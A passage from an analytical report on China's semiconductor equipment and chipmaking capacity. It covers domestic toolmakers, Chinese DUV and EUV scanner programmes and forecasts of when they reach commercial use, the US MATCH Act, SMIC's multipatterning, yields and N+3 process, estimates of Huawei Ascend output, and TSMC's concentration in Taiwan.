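The two sets of figures are hard to reconcile. China accounted for roughly two-fifths of the world's spending on chipmaking equipment in 2024. If that share was the same for every type of machine, and Chinese toolmakers sold nothing abroad, their 7 per cent of world deposition sales would be about 17 per cent of Chinese purchases, and their 11 per cent of dry etching sales a little over a quarter. Fast growth in 2025 might have lifted the etching share above 40 per cent, but the deposition share is unlikely to have risen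 that far. The association may be counting machines rather than money. CSET may also miss some sales, because it relies on revenue that companies report to TechInsights and leaves out tools that a conglomerate builds only for itself. Both sources show Chinese toolmakers gaining market share, but 40 per cent is probably too high as a share of spending.

Chinese firms' shares also vary within each type of equipment. In 2024 they had over 10 per cent of world sales in physical vapour deposition but less than 1 per cent in atomic layer deposition, which matters most for advanced chips. In lithography, most of the 18 per cent comes from machines for older chips and for packaging. Dutch and Japanese firms together had 96 per cent of the world lithography market.

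Since the end of 2025, the Chinese government has required factories that add capacity to buy at least half of their equipment from domestic firms. Tom's Hardware thinks that this guarantees customers for Chinese scanners. That seems doubtful. If the requirement applies to spending, and lithography takes a quarter of a factory's budget, the factory can import every scanner and still comply by buying two-thirds of everything else in China:

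domestic share = 75% × 2/3 = 50%

The requirement will probably do more for companies that already sell good etching and deposition machines.

Naura, a Beijing company that makes both, is the largest of them. Its revenue rose from 6 billion yuan in 2020 to 27 billion in the first nine months of 2025, and it has orders into 2027. It was probably the sixth-largest equipment maker in the world in 2025. Tom's Hardware ranks it fifth, ahead of the American metrology company KLA, but in Tung's figures for the third quarter of that year, KLA's share was about twice Naura's. AMEC, which specialises in etching, has around 5 per cent of world sales of dry etching machines, about the same as Naura. Its revenue grew by more than 30 per cent in 2025.

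SiCarrier is newer and harder to assess. It grew out of Huawei in 2021, with money from the Shenzhen government, and BIS put it on the Entity List in December 2024. Three months later it showed about 30 machines for etching, deposition, metrology and testing at a trade fair in Shanghai. By September 2025 it reportedly had more than 10 billion yuan of orders, but chipmakers in China have few alternatives, so the orders don't establish how well the machines work.

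Buying foreign companies can make a country's progress look faster than it is. CSET credits China with 35 per cent of the small market for dry stripping machines, which remove used photoresist. The leading supplier is Mattson Technology, a US-based company that a Beijing state investor bought in 2016.

Despite the growth of China's toolmakers, a co-founder of SMIC and the heads of Naura, the memory maker YMTC and the design-software firm Empyrean jointly described the country's equipment industry as "small, fragmented, and weak" in March 2026. They asked the government to consolidate it.

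### The first Chinese immersion scanners

For most of its history, China's lithography effort consisted of Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), founded in 2002. Its only steady sales have been of i-line machines, which are used mostly for packaging. They use 365 nm ultraviolet light, a longer wavelength than any DUV machine uses. In the early 2010s SMEE earned about $50 million from a 248 nm krypton fluoride scanner, then dropped it because few customers were interested. It built a prototype 90 nm scanner in 2011. AI Futures Project finds no commercial sales of that machine since, but Tom's Hardware reports that it was in mass production by May 2025.

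SMEE announced an immersion scanner for 28 nm chips in 2023, but no factory is known to have installed one. In December 2025 it won a government contract worth about 110 million yuan for a krypton fluoride scanner, not the 28 nm machine as rumoured. The specified overlay error was 15 nm, six times that of ASML's best immersion models. DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026) reports that, according to SMEE, more than 90 per cent of the key components in its newer machines are Chinese. That would make the machines hard to embargo, but it doesn't show that they can print finer circuits.

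A second company, Yuliangsheng, has moved faster. It is a subsidiary of SiCarrier, and former Huawei engineers reportedly make up much of its staff. SMIC has been testing Yuliangsheng's immersion scanner since 2025. The Financial Times compared the scanner's design to ASML's NXT:1950i, which came out in 2008 or 2009.

On 27 July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun making immersion DUV scanners. ASML lost roughly $44 billion in market value. The next day Reuters, citing one unnamed source, identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group. The government set up Aishengna in August 2023 with 7 billion yuan of capital, and it is thought to have absorbed engineers from SMEE and Yuliangsheng.

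Aishengna reportedly plans to make about five scanners in 2026 and 20 in 2027. The first are due to go to the foundries SMIC and Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT, which will test them on production lines but not yet use them for volume output. ASML ships around 130 immersion scanners a year, so Aishengna's five would equal just under 4 per cent of its output. If ASML raises its immersion capacity by 30 per cent in 2027, as planned, Aishengna's 20 would equal about 12 per cent.

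According to the reports, the scanner can make 28 nm chips with single exposures, and 7 nm or even 5 nm chips with multipatterning. Aishengna has not published the scanner's throughput (wafers exposed per hour) or its overlay (how accurately it aligns each layer of a chip with the layers below). Without those two numbers, the 7 nm claim means little, because a scanner with poor overlay might make a few working 7 nm chips in a laboratory but far too many faulty ones in a factory.

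The origin of the parts is also uncertain. Tom's Hardware first reported that many critical components come from Japan, and that late deliveries had limited production in 2026 to five machines. Its later article treats the parts' Japanese origin as unconfirmed, though it considers lasers and precision optics the most likely gaps in China's domestic supply. If the first report is right, Japan could stop production by refusing to sell the parts.

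Even an all-Chinese scanner would probably be used with a Japanese track, the machine that applies photoresist to the wafer. Tokyo Electron had 89 per cent of the world market for tracks in 2022. Kingsemi, a track maker in Shenyang, has reached the 28 nm generation and is working towards 14 nm. The photoresist comes mostly from Japan too.

### A prototype that makes light

China's EUV programme is at a much earlier stage. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype early that year. It could produce EUV light but had not yet exposed a wafer. More than 3,000 researchers reportedly work on the programme, with Huawei as coordinator. The prototype contains parts from older ASML machines and components that intermediaries bought second-hand from ASML's suppliers. About 100 recent graduates take such parts apart and reassemble them to learn how they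 work. People in the project told Reuters that it would have been "nearly impossible" without former ASML employees.

One obstacle is the power of the light source. ASML's production sources deliver about 600 watts, while a group at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached around 100. Photoresist needs a certain dose of light, so a source with a sixth of the power exposes wafers at roughly a sixth of the speed. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) describes a prototype from Langdao Silex, a Shanghai start-up, which says the device is 90 per cent Chinese. The prototype has a fortieth of the power of ASML's sources and is three to five years from mass production.

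The Chinese government wants working chips from the Shenzhen machine by 2028, but Reuters' sources thought 2030 was more realistic. Even after the machine makes a few working chips, commercial production would still be far off. ASML sent its first EUV test machines to customers in 2006, but TSMC and Samsung did not use EUV in commercial production until 2019.

### When China might replace ASML

AI Futures Project has tried to forecast when Chinese immersion scanners will be used for large-scale commercial production of 7 nm chips, and Chinese EUV scanners for that of 5 nm chips. A prototype or first delivery does not count, because making chips reliably and cheaply takes years of further work with a chipmaker.

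The method is simple. The forecasters measure how long ASML or the world industry took to get from some early step to the milestone, and add that period to the year in which China took the same step. They do this in two ways, with the history of the whole industry and by matching China's latest machine to an old ASML one. For immersion DUV, the industry history gives:

2002 + 30 = 2032

2011 + 27 = 2038

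The 30 years run from 1988, when Nikon delivered the first DUV scanner for research, to 2018, when TSMC began commercial 7 nm production. SMEE's founding in 2002 serves as the Chinese equivalent of 1988, so adding 30 years gives 2032. The 27 years run from 1991, when ASML shipped its first krypton fluoride scanner, to 2018. SMEE sold its first krypton fluoride scanner in 2011, so adding 27 years gives 2038. The midpoint of the two dates is 2035.

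| Technology | Chinese starting point | Years added | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV, 7 nm | SMEE founded, 2002 | 30 (1988 to 2018) | 2032 |
| Immersion DUV, 7 nm | SMEE's first krypton fluoride scanner, 2011 | 27 (1991 to 2018) | 2038 |
| Immersion DUV, 7 nm | Yuliangsheng prototype of 2025, matched to ASML in 2007 | 8 (to a scanner capable of 7 nm, 2015) | 2033 |
| Immersion DUV, 7 nm | The same prototype | 11 (to TSMC's production, 2018) | 2036 |
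| EUV, 5 nm | Made in China 2025 plan, 2015 | 23 (1997 to 2020) | 2038 |
| EUV, 5 nm | Start of serious efforts, 2021 | 23 (1997 to 2020) | 2044 |
| EUV, 5 nm | Prototype of 2025, matched to ASML in 2008 | 12 (to 2020) | 2037 |
| EUV, 5 nm | The same prototype, matched to ASML in 2006 | 14 (to 2020) | 2039 |

The forecasters treat these dates as a starting point to be adjusted for other evidence. Chinese engineers know which approaches worked, so they can skip some of ASML's dead ends, such as its attempt to make EUV light from xenon. They can also hire ASML's former staff, steal its secrets and take apart its machines, and the government will pay for work that no commercial investor would fund. AI may speed up the software and simulation, although much of the work consists of physical experiments. But China's suppliers of optics and materials have far less experience than Zeiss or Trumpf,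 the German company that makes ASML's EUV lasers. Export controls on other machines also make it harder to run the advanced test lines that a new scanner needs.

The calculation's main weakness is that it relies on a single example. SMEE is also a poor stand-in for ASML, because its krypton fluoride scanner did not lead to anything further. The 30 years up to 2018 include a long period in which chipmakers were still working through older nodes and learning to do multipatterning. SMIC already makes 7 nm chips with ASML's scanners, so it has the process and lacks only a Chinese-made scanner. This favours the earlier dates for DUV, but there is no such head start for EUV.

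Other forecasts are more optimistic about China. In March 2026 Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis predicted that China would have fully domestic DUV machines by 2030, but that its EUV machines would not yet be in commercial use. The Chinese industry leaders who called their equipment sector weak proposed stable 14 nm production on domestic machines and a trial 7 nm line, apparently by the end of the 2026–2030 plan. A trial line by 2030 would be consistent with volume production in the early 2030s.

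The July news about Aishengna did not refute the forecast, although some investors thought it did. The news concerned a first delivery of five scanners for testing, while the forecast is about commercial 7 nm production. The forecasters already knew that Yuliangsheng planned mass production in 2027, and they expected the resulting scanner to resemble ASML's NXT:1950i. ASML shipped that model in 2009, nine years before TSMC's 7 nm chips. Adding nine years to 2026 gives 2035, the midpoint of the forecast.

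The news will matter more if the new scanner is as good as its makers reportedly say. ASML's first scanner capable of 7 nm, the NXT:1980Di, came out in 2015, three years before TSMC's 7 nm production. If Aishengna's machine matches it, the same reasoning gives 2029. Overlay and throughput figures from SMIC's production lines and the number of scanners Aishengna delivers in 2027 would help decide between these two comparisons. So far, more evidence supports the comparison with the older model.

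### What still crosses

If Chinese firms supplied 35 per cent of China's chipmaking equipment in 2025, foreign firms still supplied most of it. China spent a record $49.5 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024. Spending fell in 2025, but the industry association SEMI expects China to remain the largest buyer until at least 2027.

ASML sold €8.9 billion of machines to China in 2024, as Chinese factories stocked up ahead of tighter controls. That was 41 per cent of its system sales, which exclude servicing. The share fell to 33 per cent in 2025 and about 20 per cent in 2026. Sales to China in euros have probably fallen less steeply, by about a fifth in the past year, because ASML's total sales are expected to grow from €32.7 billion in 2025 to €43–45 billion in 2026.

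Under current rules, some Chinese factories can still buy the NXT:1980Di if the Dutch government grants a licence, but SMIC cannot get new immersion scanners for its advanced lines. Whether a factory is eligible depends on what it makes, which outsiders may find hard to check once the machine is installed.

Japan is the other large source. Chinese chipmakers bought nearly $34 billion of Japanese equipment between 2020 and 2024, according to Nikkei Asia's analysis of Chinese customs data. Little of the recent trade is in immersion scanners. Nikon, the only other company that makes them commercially, sold 11 worldwide in its 2024 financial year and none in the first three quarters of the next. American toolmakers still sell to China, but less than before. Applied Materials expects its Chinese revenue to fall by $600–710 million in its current financial year.

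Some of these machines are never used to make chips. Industry executives told Nikkei Asia that Chinese companies often buy foreign equipment to study how its parts fit together. A Naura engineer said chipmakers also share settings and data from their foreign machines with Chinese toolmakers, who use the information to tune their own machines.

Parts and repairs matter as much as new machines, because every advanced chip that China makes still depends on ASML scanners already installed there. Lasers wear out, and optics and stages need regular adjustment. Servicing and upgrades brought ASML €2.8 billion worldwide in the second quarter of 2026, or 30 per cent of its sales. Peter Wennink, its former chief executive, has said that ASML can service most of its machines in China, but not with export-controlled spare parts of American origin. Chinese factories have prepared for tighter limits by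 using independent engineers and grey-market parts to keep older scanners running. It is uncertain how long that could work for the most precise machines.

### The MATCH Act

American toolmakers are not allowed to service advanced Chinese factories, but their Dutch and Japanese competitors often are. In April 2026, members of Congress from both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act to end this difference. Senator Ricketts's office (2026) says the bill is also needed because Chinese firms use subsidiaries and front companies to get around controls on particular companies.

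The original bill would have told the Commerce Department to identify "chokepoint" equipment that China cannot make, with immersion DUV scanners as the main example. It would then have banned selling or servicing such machines anywhere in China. Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* also lists cryogenic etching machines, which cut very deep holes at low temperatures. All factories of SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, CXMT and YMTC would have faced further restrictions. Allies would have had 150 days to adopt matching rules. If they did not, the US would have applied its own controls to foreign machines that used American technology, software or components.

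The bill would put a deadline on the diplomacy Washington has used until now, and in effect make the Dutch and Japanese exemption from the foreign direct product rule conditional. It would also write agency rules into law, making them harder for a president to trade away in talks with Beijing.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April. Its chairman, Brian Mast, argued in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026) that without these tools China could not make its own chips, probably for years to come. This is close to the truth for new advanced production lines, but Chinese factories could keep making many older chips with the scanners they already own. A ban on servicing would also threaten existing production.

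The Dutch government objects mainly to the bill's reach. *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026) reports that Trade Minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to", and that ASML might be unable to do business in China at all. Prime Minister Rob Jetten has called the bill ill-advised and unnecessary, given the controls already in place. Other European governments support him, according to *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (ABC News, 2026). EU trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič has also insisted that allies should agree on such restrictions through consultation.

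Dutch members of parliament also warn that the MATCH Act could undermine the technological lead Washington wants to protect (The Hague Insider, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, 2026). ASML told them that the restrictions could backfire and provoke Chinese retaliation. The company has a financial interest in opposing the restrictions, but China's control of rare earths makes retaliation a serious possibility.

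IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk. The investment research firm Morningstar put the figure at €5–7 billion, or roughly 11 to 16 per cent of the sales that ASML expects for 2026. It added that demand from other customers is strong enough that ASML could redirect most of the scanners to them. Lost servicing revenue would be harder to replace, since the machines that need servicing are already in China.

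Support in Congress for the MATCH Act grew in the autumn, after allegations that a Singapore company, Megaspeed, had helped divert Nvidia chips to China. On 8 December 2026 the House and Senate published separate drafts of the annual defence bill, both containing the same text of the act. The drafts keep the 150-day deadline and require a licence for servicing machines at Chinese factories, according to *Jetten says Europe must decide ‘our own economic future’ on MATCH Act* (Stan, 2026). They exempt foreign-owned factories in China, and the rules would expire after five years.

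Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, considers this version softer than the original, but he told Reuters that it would still ban the use of American technology in several critical tools that China can buy today (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*).

Shortly before the drafts appeared, Democratic senator Ruben Gallego called the bill too broad and suggested that it might have to wait until 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). A delay is less likely now that both drafts include it. Sjoerdsma flew to Washington on 9 December to lobby against the bill, with a House vote possible that week. Both chambers must still pass the same text, and the president must sign it. If that happens by the end of December and the 150 days start then,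 the Netherlands and Japan will have until about the end of May 2027 to match the American rules.

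## Factories for processors

SMIC, China's largest foundry, makes 7 nm-class processors without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. Nikkei Asia reports that SMIC still relies on foreign machines acquired before the export controls. To make lines much finer than those machines can print directly, the factory must repeat many steps, which takes time and ruins some chips. Factories in the US-aligned chain do not have this problem, but most of the advanced ones are in Taiwan.

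### Multipatterning

An immersion scanner cannot print lines less than about 72 nm apart in one exposure, and factories usually stay near 80. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, describe a teardown of the Kirin 9030, a phone processor that SMIC makes for Huawei. One layer has wires 40 nm apart. They infer that SMIC made it by self-aligned double patterning, which works roughly like this:

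1. The scanner prints lines 80 nm apart, and an etching machine turns them into narrow ridges of a temporary material.
2. A deposition machine covers the ridges and the gaps between them with an even film.
3. An etching machine cuts straight down. It removes the film from the flat surfaces but leaves a thin wall on each side of every ridge.
4. Another etch removes the ridges. Each ridge leaves two walls behind, so the walls are 40 nm apart.
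5. The scanner exposes the wafer again, with a different mask, to mark where the circuit needs breaks in these long lines. A dense layer may need several such cuts.
6. A final etch transfers the pattern into the material below.

For finer lines, the factory uses the walls as new ridges and repeats steps 2 to 4. Each round halves the spacing:

final spacing = printed spacing / 2ⁿ

Here n is the number of rounds. The Kirin's lowest wires are 32.5 nm apart, so SMIC probably printed them 130 nm apart and halved the spacing twice.

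A simpler method is to print and etch every second line, then print the lines in between. The second exposure has to land exactly midway between the first lines. If lines and gaps are both 20 nm wide, an overlay error of 2.5 nm shrinks one gap to 17.5 nm and widens the next to 22.5 nm. Self-aligned walls avoid this error, but the cuts still have to line up, and small differences in the film make the lines uneven. Ahmad and Wagner measured widths alternating between about 21.5 and 24 nm in the finest wires.

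Extra exposures also take scanner time. A scanner that handles 330 wafers an hour can finish 330 layers an hour if each needs one exposure, but only 110 if each needs three. SMIC cannot get new immersion scanners for its advanced lines, so every added exposure reduces the number of wafers it can complete. An EUV scanner could print the 40 nm layer in one exposure.

### Yield and chip size

A speck of dust or a misplaced cut can ruin the chip it lands on. If such defects fall at random, the yield, meaning the share of chips that work, is

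Y = e^(−A × D)

where A is the chip's area in square centimetres and D is the number of fatal defects per square centimetre. A 300 mm wafer holds about 90 chips of 6 cm², which is roughly the size of a large accelerator die. The number that work is then:

at D = 0.1: 90 × e^(−0.6) ≈ 49

at D = 0.3: 90 × e^(−1.8) ≈ 15

These defect rates are illustrative, because SMIC does not publish its own. Tripling the defect rate cuts output by about a quarter for a phone processor, but by more than two-thirds for a 6 cm² die.

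| Chip area | Chips per wafer | Working at D = 0.1 | Working at D = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 cm² (phone processor) | 450 | 391 | 296 |
| 4 cm² | 143 | 96 | 43 |
| 6 cm² | 90 | 49 | 15 |
| 8 cm² | 64 | 29 | 6 |

Multipatterning raises the density of fatal defects, D. If a process needs 20 extra exposures and each adds 0.005 fatal defects per square centimetre, D rises from 0.1 to 0.2, and the number of working 6 cm² chips per wafer falls from 49 to 27. Using Chinese-made machines can raise D further. Nikkei Asia reported that SMIC had lost significant yield by using them but was continuing trials of them.

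The formula predicts somewhat too few usable large chips. Defects tend to cluster, so several may hit the same chip and leave its neighbours intact. Designers can also switch off the faulty part of a chip and sell it as a weaker product. On the other hand, the formula doesn't subtract chips that have no defect but run too slowly or use too much power.

The few published yields for SMIC are outside estimates. Tom's Hardware reports that only about 20 per cent of the dies SMIC makes for Cambricon, a Chinese accelerator designer, are usable. For a 6 cm² die, that would imply a defect density (D) of about 0.27 per cm². The article contrasts this yield with the more than 60 per cent achieved in TSMC's 2 nm test runs, but the comparison means little unless the chips are about the same size.

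Epoch AI assumes a 70 per cent yield for an earlier Kirin of 137 mm², which implies almost the same defect rate, 0.26. At that rate, the yield for an 800 mm² die would be 12 per cent. This helps to explain why Huawei went from two dies of about 665 mm² each in the Ascend 910C to two of about 400 mm² each in its successor, the Ascend 950. With the same assumptions, a wafer produces around 14 good dies of the larger size, enough for seven accelerators, or 51 of the smaller, enough for 25.

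### SMIC's N+2 and N+3 processes

SMIC began shipping 7 nm-class chips in about 2022, using a process called N+1. Its N+2 process became widely known in 2023 through Huawei's Kirin 9000s. With that chip, Huawei returned to making its own phone processors, three years after losing TSMC as a manufacturer. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) established from measurements of the Kirin 9030 that it uses the next version, N+3.

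N+3's dimensions are closer to those of an improved 7 nm process than a 5 nm one, though some people in the industry call it 5 nm. Ahmad and Wagner calculate that N+3 has 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with 107.7 million for TSMC's N6, which uses some EUV, and around 138 million for TSMC's N5. That makes N+3 about 18 per cent less dense than N5. TechInsights also found N+3 significantly behind the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung.

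SMIC got this density partly by redesigning the standard cells, the small blocks of transistors that designers combine into circuits. In N+3 the cells are 228 nm high, down from 252 nm in N+2, and the gates are closer together. SMIC saved space by giving each transistor only two fins and by placing electrical contacts directly above the active part of the transistor. TSMC's N6 does not place contacts there. Ahmad and Wagner also found only one set of cells in the Kirin, whereas N6 offers a compact set and a faster one.

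The finest wires in SMIC's N+3 process are closer together than those in Intel's Panther Lake, a much newer kind of processor, where the spacing is 36 nm. This doesn't make SMIC's process better, because these wires only make connections within a cell, and Intel has moved power wiring to the back of the chip, which leaves room for wider spacing on the front.

SMIC's disadvantage is clearer in power use. The Kirin's fastest core draws 4.5 watts, while Apple's low-power core draws one watt and does 20 per cent more integer work. Apple's cores are better designed as well as better manufactured, so manufacturing accounts for only part of the difference.

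Experts disagree about whether N+3 can make large accelerators. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) predicts that yields will be too low and that China might continue mainly for national pride. But Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC makes the Ascend 950PR, one of the two versions of the 950, on N+3, and that Huawei wants about 750,000 of them in 2026. The smaller dies may explain much of the disagreement. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* suggests that smaller dies joined by advanced packaging could give Chinese designers reasonable yields. "Not viable" may also mean unprofitable, which matters less to a company with state support and no legal access to TSMC.

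### What SMIC can still improve

SMIC has not published plans for its next processes. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that a future N+4 could match the density of TSMC's N5, which entered production in 2020. N+4 would need quadruple patterning on more layers. N+5 could reach about 164 million transistors per square millimetre by moving power wiring to the back of the wafer, but SMIC would pay much more than its competitors do.

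Huawei's alternative is LogicFolding, which splits a circuit between two dies and bonds them face to face. This shortens the longest wires, so the chip can run faster or use less power. Huawei reports that its first folded phone chip has 54 per cent more transistors for its footprint and uses 41 per cent less power. The company aims to match the density of a 1.4 nm process by 2031.

That comparison favours Huawei because it counts the transistors in every layer but only the area of one. Ahmad and Wagner use the same method to give a figure of 460 million transistors per square millimetre for a 2026 AMD accelerator, against 295 million in their version of Huawei's roadmap for 2031. Huawei doesn't plan to fold an Ascend until 2030. A stack works only if both dies work, and large accelerators produce far more heat than phone chips.

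One advantage of LogicFolding for China is that export controls don't cover most of the bonding machines. The Dutch company Besi, which makes machines that bond dies to wafers, earned 45 per cent of its revenue in China in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27 per cent in the first half of that year. Not all of those machines are for processors, but the increase suggests that Chinese factories are preparing for more stacking.

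### Hua Hong and Huawei's factories

SMIC is no longer the only Chinese company trying to make advanced processors. Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, used to make only older kinds of chip. heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* cites a Reuters report that Hua Hong expects to make several thousand 7 nm wafers a month by the end of 2026. According to Ahmad and Wagner, SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong because the government told it to. Controls on SMIC alone will become less effective if other companies can run its processes.

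Huawei has also backed factories of its own. Patel and colleagues estimate that its network spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. They believe Huawei owns and operates several plants through other companies.

Nikkei Asia's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output* identifies two Huawei-linked manufacturers in southern China. PengXinWei runs pilot lines and serves as a research base for Huawei. Dongguan Guangmao, founded in late 2023 with support from Huawei and the city government, aims to make chips below 10 nm. Neither is known to produce accelerators in volume. Huawei's equipment purchases show it is serious about manufacturing, but machines bought for research or for older chips do not increase its output of advanced chips.

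### How many advanced wafers China makes

Published estimates of China's capacity differ by more than a factor of two. In February 2026 Nikkei Asia's sources put output at 7 and 5 nm below 20,000 wafers a month. They said China wanted 100,000 within one or two years, and one source mentioned a further 500,000 by 2030. Patel and colleagues estimated that SMIC alone would have capacity for 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below by the end of 2025, 60,000 a year later and 80,000 by the end of 2027, which they called a conservative estimate.

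Part of the gap may come from comparing actual output with installed capacity, and part from estimators grouping nodes differently. Tom's Hardware gives 30,000–50,000 wafers a month in 2025 for everything at 22 nm and below, which includes SMIC's 14 nm chips. If that range is right, 45,000 for 7 nm alone is probably too high.

SMIC's accounts do not show how much advanced capacity it has, because the company does not describe any of its plants as advanced. Its factories ran at 93.7 per cent of capacity in the second quarter of 2026 (James, 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*). Revenue rose again in the third quarter, to $3.19 billion, with 90.8 per cent coming from China (Ma, 2026, *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*). But the AI-related products that SMIC's co-chief executive singled out were power chips, specialty memory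 and controllers, none of which needs a 7 nm process.

By a rough calculation, Huawei's phones may use more of SMIC's advanced capacity than its Ascend accelerators do. At 25 accelerators a wafer, 750,000 Ascend 950PRs would take 30,000 wafers a year, or 2,500 a month. Huawei also sells tens of millions of phones, and 30 million Kirin chips a year, at about 310 working chips a wafer, would take 8,000 wafers a month. If the true defect rate were 0.5 instead of 0.26, the Ascends would need about 6,500 wafers a month and the phone chips about 11,000, leaving little of the 20,000 wafers a month for anyone else.

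This fits Patel and colleagues' conclusion that SMIC can make enough dies for Huawei, and that memory is the tighter limit. Smaller designers are worse off. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, think SMIC limits China's accelerators more immediately than design skill does. According to Nikkei Asia, central and local governments help decide who gets the wafers. Huawei comes first, followed by Cambricon, Alibaba's chip company T-Head and the computer maker Sugon.

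### How many Ascends Huawei makes

Estimates of Huawei's accelerator output vary even more than estimates of wafer capacity. Some are for finished accelerators and others are for dies, and each current Ascend needs two dies.

According to *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, a September 2025 Bloomberg report carried by Gulf News, Huawei planned for up to 1 million dies in 2025 and up to 1.6 million in 2026. At two dies per accelerator, that is enough for at most 500,000 accelerators in 2025 and 800,000 in 2026. The plans include dies already in stock and depend on Huawei's own yield forecasts, according to details reproduced by IEEE ComSoc, an engineers' society.

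McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, takes the top of the range of public estimates for 2025 as his median case and assumes that production then grows quickly. His high case doubles every number to test whether Huawei could rival Nvidia even then. Patel and colleagues count the available dies and memory and treat the scarcer one as the limit. Epoch AI calculates how many accelerators Huawei could build with memory from each source, including smuggled and slower memory, and adds up the totals.

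| Estimate | 2025 | 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | 200,000 | – | Official statement, June 2025 |
| Gulf News | Up to 500,000 | 800,000 | Huawei's planned dies, divided by two |
| McGuire, median | 400,000 | 1 million | Top of public estimates, then assumed growth |
| McGuire, high | 800,000 | 2 million | Double the median |
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | 250,000–300,000 | Dies and memory; 2026 with Chinese HBM only |
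| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million | Memory from all sources |

McGuire attributes an estimate of 200,000–300,000 accelerators for 2025 to SemiAnalysis, but appears to have confused it with SemiAnalysis's forecast for 2026, since Patel and colleagues, who work there, give 805,000 for 2025. Epoch AI's figure agrees with theirs, but it provides less support than an independent estimate would because it uses SemiAnalysis's data on memory. For 2026, Epoch AI's higher number is more plausible than Patel and colleagues' because it includes the 950PR, which does not need HBM. The Wall Street Journal has also reported that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million, though its actual output may differ.

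Past sales are weak evidence of how much SMIC produces. Patel and colleagues count 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly the older single-die 910B, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were two-die 910Cs. These needed roughly 2 million dies, fewer than the 2.9 million that they say Huawei obtained from TSMC. McGuire suspects that SMIC made few or none of these dies, while Patel and colleagues expected it to make enough in 2025 for a million 910Cs. Sales of the 950PR will be better evidence because it uses SMIC's N+3 process, which did not exist when Huawei was stockpiling TSMC's dies.

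Even the higher estimates leave Huawei far behind Nvidia. Epoch AI converts its figure of 1.5 million Ascends into 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4 per cent of the 23 million it expects from Nvidia in 2026. Other Chinese designers add to China's total. In *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread*, published in the state newspaper Global Times, Ma (2026) reports that MetaX began mass production of its C600 in May on an entirely domestic process, and that Huawei has brought the next Ascend, the 960DT, forward by three quarters to early 2027. An earlier launch may help, but it does not by itself increase the number of wafers SMIC can produce.

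### TSMC and the concentration in Taiwan

TSMC's capacity at 2 nm alone is due to reach 100,000 wafers a month, according to TechNode's *TSMC's 2nm monthly capacity to reach 100,000 wafers* (2026). That equals China's target for 7 and 5 nm combined. Each TSMC wafer also holds far more transistors. Even its older N3P process, which Nvidia uses for its Rubin accelerators, has about 224 million transistors per square millimetre. Across all nodes, TSMC processes around 1.3 million wafers a month.

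Tung puts Taiwan's share of the world foundry market at more than 78 per cent. This figure probably includes Taiwanese companies' plants abroad, so it overstates the share of chips made on the island. But the island does dominate production of the most advanced processors. TSMC's 2 nm plants are there, in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung.

The largest attempt to change this is in Arizona. TSMC began making 4 nm chips there in late 2024 and plans to add 3 and 2 nm. In April 2025 it said that Arizona would eventually have about 30 per cent of its capacity at 2 nm and below, which would still leave most of that capacity in Taiwan. The first Nvidia wafers made in Arizona had to go to Taiwan for packaging. Intel makes its most advanced processors in Arizona too, but has won few large outside customers.

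In Japan, TSMC's first plant, in Kumamoto, makes chips at 12 nm and above. Rapidus, a Japanese company with heavy government funding, produced its first 2 nm test transistors in 2025 and aims for mass production in 2027. Samsung, in South Korea, is the most established alternative to TSMC and already makes 2 nm chips. But it had less than 6 per cent of foundry revenue in mid-2026, and customers would have to redesign their chips to move there, because each foundry's process has its own design rules.

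An earthquake, blockade or war in Taiwan could stop most production of American accelerators. SMIC's plants in Shanghai and Beijing would keep their capacity, though they might lose imported parts and materials. China's factories are much less advanced, but the US-aligned chain is more exposed to this risk.

### Chinese designers at TSMC

The American rules bar TSMC from supplying Huawei without a licence, and Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its export control list in 2025. But until recently, other Chinese designers could use TSMC's best processes for less powerful processors, such as those for phones and cars.

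The test for these orders came from a US rule of January 2025. TSMC could overcome the presumption that an advanced processor was a restricted accelerator if it packaged the chip outside China, or an approved packaging company did the packaging, and the packager confirmed that the finished product had fewer than 30 billion transistors. The rule estimated the count from the chip's size:

transistor count ≈ density of the process × area of the dies

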